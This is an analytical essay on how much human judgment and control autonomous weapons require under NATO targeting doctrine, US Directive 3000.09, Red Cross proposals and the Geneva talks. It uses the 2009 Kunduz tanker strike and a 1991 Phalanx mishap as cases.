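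These orders show that armed forces already give permission in advance without knowing which object a crew will shoot at. A ship's captain who leaves an automatic gun switched on does the same. But the permission usually has a limited purpose, and someone can withdraw it if an airliner appears. The crew can also watch the area around the ship, and the gun defends against approaching objects. An officer who sends a weapon to search for targets over a distant valley may have none of these advantages.

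### A rule for an autonomous weapon

A rule of engagement is an order, and only people can obey orders. A rule for an autonomous weapon would therefore have to specify when commanders and operators may launch the weapon, how they must set it and when they must recall it. The relief operation might use a rule like the one below. Some of its terms come from NATO's target selection standards, which are criteria for detecting and engaging future targets, including how precisely sensors must locate them.

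**Example rule (invented for illustration; not a NATO rule)**

| Element | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Permission | The air component commander may approve the launch of one loitering anti-radar weapon at a time |
| Target type | Truck-mounted fire-control radars of one named model |
| Area | A box 12 km by 8 km under the air corridor, except within 3 km of the airport or the village |
| Time limit | One named night, from 02:00 to 05:00; the weapon must stop searching 40 minutes after launch |
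| Checks before launch | Within the previous hour, staff have found no friendly or civilian radar of that model in the box |
| Collateral damage | The estimate for a strike anywhere in the permitted area is zero civilian casualties |
| Recall condition | The operator must call the weapon off if civilians approach a possible target or the surveillance drone loses its picture; if the control link fails, the weapon must fly to an empty disposal area without attacking |
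| Exclusion | No attack may rest on hostile act or hostile intent |

The person who holds target engagement authority would approve a launch instead of an attack on one known radar, so the collateral damage estimate would have to cover every place the weapon might strike. If a strike at one farm in that area could cause two civilian casualties, the air component commander would have to exclude the farm or ask the task force commander to approve the launch. Staff would therefore have good reason to keep the area small, because each extra square kilometre may contain a house, and the decision could then move to a higher level.

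The time limit matters for the same reason. Under this rule, the last check for civilian radars could be up to 60 minutes old at launch and 100 minutes old when the weapon strikes. A truck at 60 kilometres an hour could drive 100 kilometres in those 100 minutes and enter the box from well outside it. The surveillance drone reduces the danger, but only if somebody watches its pictures and has a working link to the weapon.

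A machine could apply some of the terms that people use in such rules much better than others.

| Term | What a machine could test | What a person would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Radar model | Whether a signal matches a stored one | Whether that match is reliable here, and whose radar it is |
| Area and time limit | Position and time, if navigation works | Whether the area and period are still suitable |
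| Recall condition | Whether an abort signal has arrived or the link has failed | Whether what is happening on the ground is a reason to abort |
| Hostile act | Whether somebody has launched a missile | Who fired it, at whom and whether deliberately |
| Hostile intent | Movements, visible weapons and radar emissions | What the behaviour means |
| Excessive civilian harm | How many people its sensors detect | Whether killing them would be excessive |

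Hostile intent is probably the worst term in the table to leave to a machine, because it concerns what other people mean to do. Programmers could replace it with something measurable, such as by setting a weapon to attack any fire-control radar that tracks a relief aircraft for more than ten seconds. But a person would then have decided beforehand that ten seconds of tracking counts as intent. The weapon would attack a nervous crew checking an unfamiliar aircraft as well as a crew about to fire.

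People also misread intent, often because they are afraid. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin argued in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) that robots could be more cautious than soldiers because they have no need to protect themselves. This is a good argument for making an uncrewed weapon wait until somebody has fired, at least when only the weapon is at risk, but it gives little support for letting the weapon judge intent. Waiting would not help the passengers of a relief aircraft if a missile had already been fired at them.

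A soldier can act in self-defence without the Council's permission because somebody's life is in danger. An autonomous weapon has no life of its own to defend. When a ship's automatic gun shoots down a missile, it protects the crew, so the crew can claim self-defence. But if an uncrewed drone fired at soldiers who were trying to shoot it down, its commander would need some other permission. Carefully written rules of engagement would specify whether the commander had it.

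### The Kunduz tanker strike in 2009

Six years before an American gunship attacked the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, a German officer ordered an air strike on two fuel tankers outside the city. He served in the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), which NATO commanded, so the case tests NATO's rules more directly than the hospital attack does. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Hanan v. Germany* (2021) describes the strike and calls him Colonel K.

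On 3 September 2009, insurgents hijacked the tankers and killed one of the drivers. The vehicles got stuck on a sandbank in the Kunduz River, about seven kilometres from the German base, and the insurgents had people from nearby villages come to draw off the fuel. A surveillance aircraft found the tankers shortly after midnight, and its video showed many people around them. An informant, speaking through an interpreter, told the Germans that all of these people were insurgents.

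The aircraft ran low on fuel and left at 00:48. Staff Sergeant W. asked ISAF headquarters for a replacement and learned that it would send one only if the colonel declared "troops in contact", meaning that ISAF soldiers were in contact with insurgents. There had been no contact, but the colonel made the declaration at about 1 a.m., and two American F-15s arrived ten minutes later. According to press accounts of the radio traffic, the pilots asked whether the people on the sandbank were an imminent threat, and the staff sergeant said they were.

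The pilots suggested flying low over the tankers to scatter the crowd. The colonel refused. They had also recommended heavier bombs, but he chose 500-pound bombs, the smallest available, with delayed fuzes to limit their reach. His staff had the informant called at least seven times, and he kept confirming that no civilians were there. At 1:49 a.m. the aircraft dropped two bombs.

Nobody has established how many people died. An Afghan government commission counted 99 dead, including 30 civilians, while the United Nations mission in Afghanistan counted 74 dead civilians, many of them children. Germany later paid the families of 91 of the dead, without accepting legal liability.

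ISAF's rules were at issue both because the colonel obtained aircraft by reporting enemy contact that had not taken place and because he had to justify the attack by a threat that was not yet visible. He had some grounds for concern, since insurgents had carried out numerous vehicle bomb attacks in the preceding months and intelligence staff had warned of one planned against his base. But the tankers were stuck, so they posed no danger to the base until somebody freed them. ISAF's commander, General Stanley McChrystal, had also directed officers two months earlier to limit air strikes likely to harm civilians.

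German authorities reached different conclusions because they were answering different questions. The Federal Prosecutor General closed the criminal investigation in April 2010. He accepted that the colonel had believed only insurgents were present, and he considered the fighters and the tankers lawful targets. He added that even if the colonel ought to have expected several dozen civilian deaths, they would not have been out of all proportion to the military advantage. He considered any breach of ISAF's rules irrelevant to whether the attack was lawful, since those rules protected civilians more strictly than the law did.

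A parliamentary inquiry reported in October 2011 that the colonel had made procedural mistakes and partly violated ISAF's rules of engagement. It concluded that the strike could not be considered proportionate and that he should not have ordered it. However, it found his decision understandable because he had acted to protect his soldiers. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected a claim for compensation. The court found no culpable breach of the law by the colonel and accepted a lower court's finding that he could not have foreseen the presence of civilians.

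That finding is open to doubt. The United Nations mission thought it should have been apparent that many civilians were near the trucks. The prosecutor had better evidence about what the colonel believed, including the video and testimony from people in the command centre. He also pointed out that it was the middle of the night, that the nearest village was at least 850 metres away and that the pilots could not tell Taliban fighters from civilians by their clothing. But the pilots' inability to tell them apart was as much a reason for caution as an excuse for the mistake, and the seven calls were all to the same informant, so they did not provide independent confirmation.

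The colonel's refusal to let the pilots make a low pass is the hardest decision to defend. If he only wanted to stop insurgents from using the tankers as bombs, he could have let the pilots scatter the crowd before destroying the tankers. His refusal makes sense only if he also wanted to kill the fighters, which the prosecutor accepted as a lawful aim. But then the justification for the strike depended on his being right about who the people were.

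Abdul Hanan, an Afghan villager whose sons of twelve and eight died in the strike, took Germany to the European Court of Human Rights. He complained that Germany had not investigated their deaths effectively. Germany denied that the European Convention on Human Rights applied, but the court held that it covered the investigation, because Germany had kept exclusive jurisdiction over serious crimes by its troops and had a legal duty to investigate them. In February 2021 the judges unanimously found that Germany had not violated the right to life, according to the court's announcement in Blätter's *Die deutschen Ermittlungen zum Kunduz-Angriff waren ausreichend* (2021).

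The court decided only whether Germany had met its duty to investigate the air strike, not whether the strike was lawful (Verfassungsblog, 2021). In *European Court of Human Rights judgment on Germany’s responsibility in the Kunduz airstrike* (2021), ECCHR, the human rights group that supported Hanan, said it was disappointed by the outcome but considered the confirmed duty to investigate significant for future military operations abroad.

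Software could have caught one of the mistakes that night, because "troops in contact" is a factual condition. A program that compared the declaration with the positions and reports of ISAF patrols might have warned headquarters that no patrol was near the river. It could not have told from the aircraft's video which of the people collecting fuel were fighters. If the colonel had been able to send an autonomous weapon set to attack fuel tankers in that stretch of river, it might have found the right vehicles, but there would have been no pilots to suggest scattering the crowd first.

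## What human judgment over the use of force means

Nearly every government in the debate accepts that people must keep some role when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but they disagree about what that role is. The United States asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", many other states and campaigners ask for "meaningful human control", and the United Kingdom asks for "context-appropriate human involvement".

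A person can have either judgment or control without the other. An officer who studies a valley for a week and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall has exercised judgment but given up control. An operator who approves a strike every ten seconds without looking at the screen controls each shot but exercises almost no judgment. "Involvement" is vaguer than either word, since a person can be involved in an attack without being able to change it.

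### The three phrases

| Question | Appropriate human judgment (US) | Meaningful human control (original campaign version) | Context-appropriate human involvement (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must judge? | Commanders and operators | The operator and the people who plan the attack | Not specified |
| When? | Not specified; planning can count | Before each attack | Depends on the context, throughout the weapon's life |
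| About what? | How, when, where and why to use the weapon | The target, its surroundings and the likely effects | The weapon's limits, or its actions while it operates |
| Must a person approve every engagement? | No | Every attack, though one attack might include several engagements | No |

The American phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" dates from 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The right level of judgment can differ between weapons, between kinds of warfare and even between functions of the same weapon. According to the primer, the phrase requires people to decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not to control it manually.

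This flexibility is reasonable because a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea shouldn't need the same supervision as a weapon that searches a town for vehicles. The US government has also argued that automatic functions can make attacks more accurate and so put fewer civilians at risk. But the Pentagon decides what is appropriate and has published no minimum, so an outsider who might be able to show that an attack was unlawful would still struggle to show that the judgment behind it fell below the required level.

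Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the term "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted it to apply to each individual attack. *Structuring Debate on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, which the group published that November, set three conditions. The operator and planners must have adequate information about the target area, the reasons for choosing a particular object and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. An officer who used a week-old briefing to launch a weapon that searches a wide area for targets would probably fail the first condition, because nobody would know what was next to the object the weapon chose.

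Other people use the same phrase to demand much less. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre require operators to make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the attack is lawful. The weapon must also be well tested and its operators properly trained. This is close to American policy, and CSIS noted that Horowitz later ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising it. A government that endorses "meaningful human control" therefore commits itself to little until it explains which version it means.

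The British phrase comes from the Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which opposes weapons that would operate without such involvement. The involvement could be supervising the weapon in real time or setting the limits within which it operates. An officer who set a small search area and a short time limit might therefore satisfy the policy even if nobody watched the weapon afterwards. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a House of Lords committee urged the government to adopt a working definition of an autonomous weapon. The government declined, so it is still unclear exactly which weapons its policy covers.

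### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 applies the American phrase to the design, testing, purchase and use of weapons. Designers must make weapons that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgment. The controls must show trained operators which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, report the weapon's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, for example by using decoys.

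A weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. The directive sets no maximum for either. A weapon that searches one square kilometre for five minutes and another that searches a whole province for two days could both comply, provided the commander intended this and the tests gave sufficient confidence in the weapon.

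Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before the forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that lawyers have reviewed the weapon and that its design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second review, they also check that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it misbehaves, and that someone will watch for changes in its surroundings or use that could make it fail. A weapon needs a new review if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it against a very different kind of target.

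The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but a law passed for the 2026 fiscal year requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver. Weapons exempt from the review include semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking equipment.

A semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets that an operator has chosen, either particular objects or a discrete group such as one formation of tanks. Choosing a type of target, such as one model of tank, is too broad to qualify. The loitering weapon in the relief operation's example rule may attack any truck-mounted radar of one named model within a box. It would therefore count as autonomous and need both approvals, even though its operator could call it off.

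Crews' tactics can also affect the classification. A missile that finds its target only after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that makes its seeker likely to detect only the target they chose. If they fired the same missile into a crowded strait without choosing a ship, the missile would select the target. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), many drones in the war in Ukraine have software that takes control for the last 500 metres. At 100 kilometres an hour, the software would fly the drone for 18 seconds, but American policy would class the drone as semi-autonomous if a pilot had already chosen the target.

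The directive does not require anyone to approve each engagement, and it does not ban weapons that attack people. A lethal autonomous weapon aimed at people needs senior review, because the exemptions for supervised defence cover only weapons that target equipment, but the reviewers may approve it. The directive also does not clearly require that operators be able to call a weapon back. It defines operator-supervised weapons separately as those whose operators can stop an engagement, which implies that operators of other autonomous weapons may lack this ability. For weapons that use AI, the department's ethical principles require an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, but they do not specify that a person must be able to do this by radio at any moment.

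When the current version of the directive appeared in 2023, an official quoted in the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* called it "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch considered it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The Congressional Research Service points out that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons. Nobody outside the government can therefore see what the senior reviewers accept as appropriate judgment, so it is hard to tell how strict their review is in practice.

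### Whether the directive is still in force

In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on making the department an "AI-first" fighting force. In early March, Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) claimed that the memo had "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment.

The evidence is against that reading. The Congressional Research Service's primer, updated on 26 March, still described the requirement as current policy. It also noted that the secretary of defense must by law notify Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, but it listed no change since January 2023. In June the president ordered an update to the directive, which would have been odd if the department had already abandoned its main requirement. Later that month a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times,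 *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*, described the requirement as the policy "at the moment".

Human Rights Watch has a better argument about where American policy is heading. On 27 February the Pentagon rejected the terms of the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its products for fully autonomous weapons. Its competitor OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use". The directive is only departmental policy, so a contract allowing any lawful use would not prevent the department from waiving or rewriting the directive's limits.

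The presidential order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to issue the update and required a review every year. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. CSIS also recommends treating the whole chain that leads to an attack as a weapon system, which could bring software that finds targets for other weapons under the same rules as the weapons themselves.

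The memorandum calls for AI systems that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and that respect the chain of command, but it doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the revised directive applied this definition strictly, officials would find it harder to approve an AI-guided weapon that nobody could contact after launch. But the memorandum also calls for eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and some officials may regard the senior review as one of them.

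The American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to warn against a rushed update. He worried that hastily fielded weapons could kill American troops or civilians in allied countries. An enemy might even manipulate a weapon to cause such an incident, hoping the host country would then close its bases to American forces. He asked whether allies had been briefed on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. The answer matters to NATO members because the directive binds American forces and not the countries that host them.

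The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for modest changes to the definitions. The September deadline has since passed, and the 2023 edition still appears to be the latest public version. The department may have issued a new one without announcing it, as it did with its revised targeting doctrine in April.

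The department also may not fully follow its existing guidelines. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

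The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, some of them at an early stage, and not all were weapons. It therefore does not show that anyone broke Directive 3000.09. But the directive relies on monitoring to catch failures after fielding, so the three officials' uncertainty is a bad sign.

### NATO's principles and its members' positions

NATO has adopted principles for AI but no common rule on autonomous weapons. In October 2021 its defence ministers approved six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Under the principle of responsibility and accountability, members are to develop and use AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and people must remain responsible. Governability includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in an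 unintended way. The wording of both closely follows the ethical principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020.

NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 kept the six principles and put more emphasis on testing and on hostile uses of AI. Neither the original strategy nor the revision bans autonomous weapons or specifies who must approve an engagement. The principles apply only to AI, so they might not cover a weapon that homes in on radar signals by fixed rules. NATO's targeting doctrine, AJP-3.9, has no separate procedure for autonomous weapons, so each member's policy would determine whether its forces could launch one.

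The members' policies differ considerably, and Belgium's is among the strictest. Its parliament called for a ban in 2018, and before the November 2026 review conference its government joined Brazil, Austria, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States opposed starting such negotiations.

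France rejects what it calls fully autonomous lethal weapons but defines them narrowly. In 2021 the defence ministry's ethics committee described them as systems that could change their own rules of operation and act outside the framework their commanders had set. It accepted other weapons with autonomous functions, under conditions. A Harpy that follows fixed rules after launch would probably fall into the second group, even though the United States would call it autonomous. A French minister and an American official could therefore give opposite answers about whether their country accepts "autonomous weapons", even if both countries allowed the same missile.

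The Netherlands has used the campaigners' phrase "meaningful human control" without adopting their strictest reading of it. In 2015 two Dutch advisory bodies concluded that people could exercise such control over a weapon that nobody could stop after launch, because they would already have made the important decisions while planning the attack. Many campaigners reject that argument.

For a NATO task force commander, these differences would work like national caveats, and he could not settle them by citing NATO's principles.

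### The Red Cross's limits

The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed much more specific limits. In its May 2021 position, it recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as those designed or used to attack human beings.

The Red Cross would allow other autonomous weapons but restrict them in four ways:

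- **Targets:** for example, only objects that are military by nature.
- **Scope:** limits on how long the weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it makes, so that people can judge and control a specific attack.
- **Situations:** for example, only places where no civilians or civilian objects are present.
- **Supervision:** people must be able to watch the weapon, intervene in time and deactivate it.

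Limiting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would exclude much of what NATO attacks. The limit would allow a weapon to search for tanks, but not to identify a bridge as a lawful target because of its location or use.

The ban on attacking people is more controversial. Its supporters can argue that a soldier's legal status may change in seconds if he surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight, while a tank is easier to recognise and usually remains a lawful target. However, a weapon that attacks a tank will often kill the crew, who may have been about to surrender, so critics may find it artificial to distinguish between the weapon's intended target and the people it kills. The rule still has practical value, because a sensor set to detect large armoured vehicles is much less likely to pick out a civilian by mistake than one set to detect people carrying long objects.

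### The talks in Geneva

The states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, and since 2017 through a formal group of governmental experts. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. In its 2023 report, the group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets that such weapons can engage and the duration, area and scale of their operation. These limits resemble the Red Cross's list, but "when necessary" lets each state decide whether to apply any of them.

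The experts then worked on a draft of possible rules. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the 18 December version of that draft, provisionally described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The American definition mentions only selecting and engaging. If a person had identified several vehicles as hostile and left the weapon to choose among them, a government could argue that the weapon did not meet the draft's description because it had not identified the targets itself.

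The group described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines parts of the American, British and campaign phrases. This helped states discuss the same text, but they disagreed about what the phrase meant. Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) reported that 42 states declared themselves ready in September 2025 to move towards negotiations based on the draft. At a meeting early in 2026, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants complained that previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability had disappeared. One delegation wanted to prohibit weapons that did not allow for human control.

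The group's chair later told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Dutch foreign minister announced that all 128 states had agreed on a text, which was not yet public, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*. The states agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Turkey put on record that it joined the consensus only on a stated understanding of those elements, according to a United Nations transcript.

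The convention's Seventh Review Conference was supposed to decide what to do with this text. It ended early on 21 November 2026, after five days of talks. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, Khaama Press reported, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The conference produced the two-year mandate to develop an instrument that may or may not be binding. The Red Cross had wanted states to draft binding rules within a year, and the UN Secretary-General had wanted them to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

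According to A News, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome "a significant achievement" because the states had at least agreed to develop an instrument, and stressed that a binding one was still possible. The mandate goes further than the previous one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the states that opposed binding negotiations in November will still be able to block a binding text in two years.

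Supporters of a treaty could remain in the convention but negotiate outside it, as states did when they banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. They would no longer need American or Russian consent, and could probably agree on stricter rules. But the main producers of autonomous weapons might never join, and NATO could then have some members inside the treaty and others outside it, as it already does with the ban on cluster munitions.

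### A warship's automatic gun

A ship's automatic missile defence is useful for comparing these standards because armed forces have relied on such weapons for decades. Suppose the captain of a NATO frigate expects an attack while sailing through a closed area of sea, and sets a Phalanx gun to automatic mode. The gun's radar detects fast objects heading towards the ship, and the gun fires at any that meet its criteria. If a missile approaches at 300 metres a second and the gun can hit it from about 1,500 metres away, the gun has about five seconds to destroy it. An officer watches the system and can stop it at any time.

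The American directive allows this use without a senior review because an operator supervises the gun, which fires at equipment to protect a crewed ship from an attack that leaves very little time to respond. The captain exercises judgment by deciding when to switch automatic mode on and off. British policy would probably accept this use too, since the crew set the gun's limits and supervise it. It also fits the Red Cross's limits well, because the gun fires at military objects in a small area without civilians.

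Article 36's version of "meaningful human control" is harder to apply, because it requires a person to start each attack by a positive action and it is unclear what counts as one attack. If each incoming missile is met by a separate attack, nobody takes that action. If the whole defence is one attack, the captain starts it by switching on automatic mode. The second reading seems more sensible, since it would be odd for a rule about protecting people to make a crew under missile attack wait for someone to press a button. But a government could stretch that reading to treat a weapon's strikes on vehicles across a province over two days as one attack.

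Small changes to the case lead to much larger disagreements. No government has ruled on the variations below, so the answers follow from the wording of each standard.

| Change to the case | US directive | UK policy | Control over each attack | Red Cross limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody supervises the gun | Needs senior review or a waiver | Possibly allowed if its limits suit the context | Doubtful, because nobody has current information | Not allowed |
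| Airliners may fly within range | Allowed with appropriate care | Probably requires closer supervision | Requires current information about nearby aircraft | Probably not allowed in automatic mode |
| The gun may also fire at swimmers | Needs senior review or a waiver | No specific ban | Requires a person to judge each attack | Prohibited |

A supervised gun can still fire at the wrong target, as one did in the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February, during an Iraqi missile attack, the American battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses enemy radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby American frigate, the *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four of its rounds hit the *Missouri*.

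People on the *Jarrett* had decided to use automatic mode, so the American requirement for judgment may well have been met, had it existed at the time. A rule that someone must approve each burst might have prevented the hit on the *Missouri*, but it could also have delayed the gun's response to a real missile. Blocking the gun from firing in the battleship's direction would have been a better precaution, though the crew would have had to keep adjusting the blocked sector as the two ships moved.

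## Whether decisions made before launch are enough

Mark Roorda argued in *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015) that decisions made before launch can be enough to keep a weapon lawful and under human control, even if nobody can watch it or call it back. Suppose an officer launches such a weapon to search a valley for tanks. Unlike an officer supervising a frigate's automatic gun, this officer can't stop the weapon, but people have already chosen the valley, the hour and the type of target, perhaps after weeks of work. Roorda wrote the paper for a NATO book on autonomous systems and used the 2008 edition of the alliance's targeting doctrine as his example.

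### Roorda's argument

Roorda argues from the legal rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, which apply to people's decisions to attack and to the effects of those decisions. No rule requires a weapon to distinguish soldiers from farmers or to weigh civilian deaths against military advantage. An artillery shell can do neither, but gunners can still use it lawfully. Roorda therefore considers it irrelevant whether robots will ever be able to make these judgments. A weapon that confuses buses with tanks would be unacceptable in a town but might be acceptable in a desert without buses.

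He then argues that every attack has a point of no return, after which no person can influence its direct violent effects. For a sniper, this is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that a crew can reprogram in flight, it comes some time after launch, when new instructions would arrive too late. For a platform that searches an area for tanks and fires at any it finds, it comes at launch, possibly long before the platform fires.

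A person decides to let the attack pass that point, and Roorda calls this the central decision. That person is the last who can check that the expected effects will comply with the law and the commander's orders, and is responsible for doing so. Roorda argues that weapons are in that sense never truly autonomous, and that describing humans as "out of the loop" relies on a very narrow idea of the loop.

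NATO's process matters to the argument because it informs the central decision, which is whether to launch the weapon. By the time an officer makes that decision, other people have set objectives, developed targets, compared weapons and imposed limits. Roorda concludes that in many situations forces may lawfully use weapons that pick their own targets, provided that the state follows similar steps and people still decide when and how to use the weapon given the conditions at the time. He does not claim that following the process guarantees a lawful attack.

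His view of the law has recent support. Nathan Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, argues that critics misunderstand the rule of distinction when they object that autonomous weapons cannot reliably tell lawful targets from protected people. The rule binds combatants, so it applies to what people do with a weapon.

Roorda goes a little too far, though, when he calls the rules "result oriented". An officer who fires blindly into a town has broken the law even if every shell happens to hit a soldier. The law also requires people to take certain steps, such as verifying the target and suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Most objections to his argument concern these duties.

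### What the person launching the weapon must know

Roorda lists at least five things that the person making the central decision has to know about:

- the situation at the time of the decision
- how the weapon should work and what effects it should have, including how well the operator can aim it
- how the situation could change before those effects occur
- how accurate the intelligence behind these judgments is
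- what the law and the operation's orders require

The officer would need to know roughly how many tanks and farm vehicles were in the valley and how the weapon's software would classify a lorry under a tarpaulin. The officer would also have to ask whether villagers will drive to market during the search, how old the drone pictures are, and whether the rules of engagement permit attacks on tanks there.

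An officer who isn't convinced that the effects will stay within the limits must postpone the launch and keep planning, or cancel it. Roorda suggests many ways to reduce the uncertainty. Planners can shrink the area, shorten the operation (especially the time between the decision and the effect) or choose a type of target that doesn't resemble anything civilian nearby. They can collect more intelligence, avoid cluttered places, warn civilians or set up a perimeter so that the situation doesn't change. They can also test or reprogram the weapon, or use a different one.

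He therefore concludes that a commander may restrict a more sophisticated weapon more tightly because it is harder to predict, even though it may be able to operate lawfully in more complicated places. A seeker that homes in on one kind of radar signal can fail in only a few ways, and an officer can learn most of them. Software meant to tell fighters from villagers may contain millions of lines of code, and the officer may have no idea how it would react to armed men at a funeral. The commander might then confine the more sophisticated weapon to an empty area where the simple one would have worked just as well.

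Machine learning has made this paradox more relevant, because engineers often cannot explain why a trained system classified an object as it did. But the paradox describes only how a cautious commander would behave. A commander who trusts the manufacturer's accuracy figures might loosen the limits instead.

### The wider loop

A few months after Roorda's chapter, the Advisory Council on International Affairs and a committee on international law gave the Dutch government similar advice. Their joint report, *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), distinguishes a narrow loop from a wider one. The narrow loop is the weapon's own process of selecting and engaging a target. The wider loop is the whole targeting process, in which people set objectives, choose the weapon and plan its use. The crew that launches a Harpy is outside the narrow loop but inside the wider one, so people still decide to use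 force, but they do so earlier.

The council defended a hard case, because it counted a weapon as autonomous only if people launch it on the understanding that nobody can stop the attack. That definition excludes a supervised gun like the Phalanx. The council held that commanders could use autonomous weapons only when they were almost certain not to violate the law, and that human control would disappear if a weapon learned to change its own rules and became unpredictable.

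The report's advice was mainly about the ten years that ended in October 2025. It expected that forces would use these weapons in that period chiefly against military vehicles, ships and aircraft where there were few or no civilians. A government that cited the report today to justify drones that hunt for people would be applying it to a use it was not written to cover.

Ekelhof later gave an example of how little the person who releases a weapon may decide. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the law and policy blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, she describes an F-16 pilot who has to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Staff have already validated the compound as a target and given the pilot its description, its coordinates, an aim point and an estimate that collateral damage will be low. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the target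 and presses a switch when the aircraft's computer indicates the best moment. Satellite signals then guide the bomb.

The pilot never sees the compound, gathers no intelligence about it and does no legal analysis. Because the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for approval by radio. Anyone who requires meaningful control by the person who releases the weapon might therefore have to object to a routine mission in a crewed aircraft. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed among many people, and that the better question is whether the armed forces as an organisation control the critical decisions.

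Her example is a good argument against requiring the last person in the chain to check everything personally, but it is weaker support for using a weapon that searches for its targets. Analysts had studied the particular compound the bomb would hit, lawyers had reviewed it and a commander had approved it, so the pilot could rely on their judgment. If an officer sends a weapon to look for "tanks in this valley", the weapon may attack a tank that nobody earlier in the process has looked at.

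The agreement between these three sources is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the sources are connected. Roorda thanked Ekelhof for commenting on his chapter, the council cited that chapter, and Ekelhof attended the council's committee meetings as an observer.

### Approving a type of target

A commander who approves attacks on enemy tanks has judged that tanks are military objectives and that destroying them is useful. That judgment does not establish whether a particular tank has broken down beside a clinic, or whether its crew are surrendering.

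Aurel Sari's *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) turns this into a legal objection based on the duty to verify targets in Additional Protocol I. Sari divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and establishing which object is the target. He argues that the duty concerns the actual person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it at launch if the weapon has not yet found its target. He contrasts this with the view of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which expects operators to complete verification before launch.

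The problem also affects proportionality, because people can weigh the expected civilian harm of an attack only after they have established that it is directed at a military objective. Sari argues that if verification is incomplete when the weapon is launched, the proportionality assessment is incomplete too.

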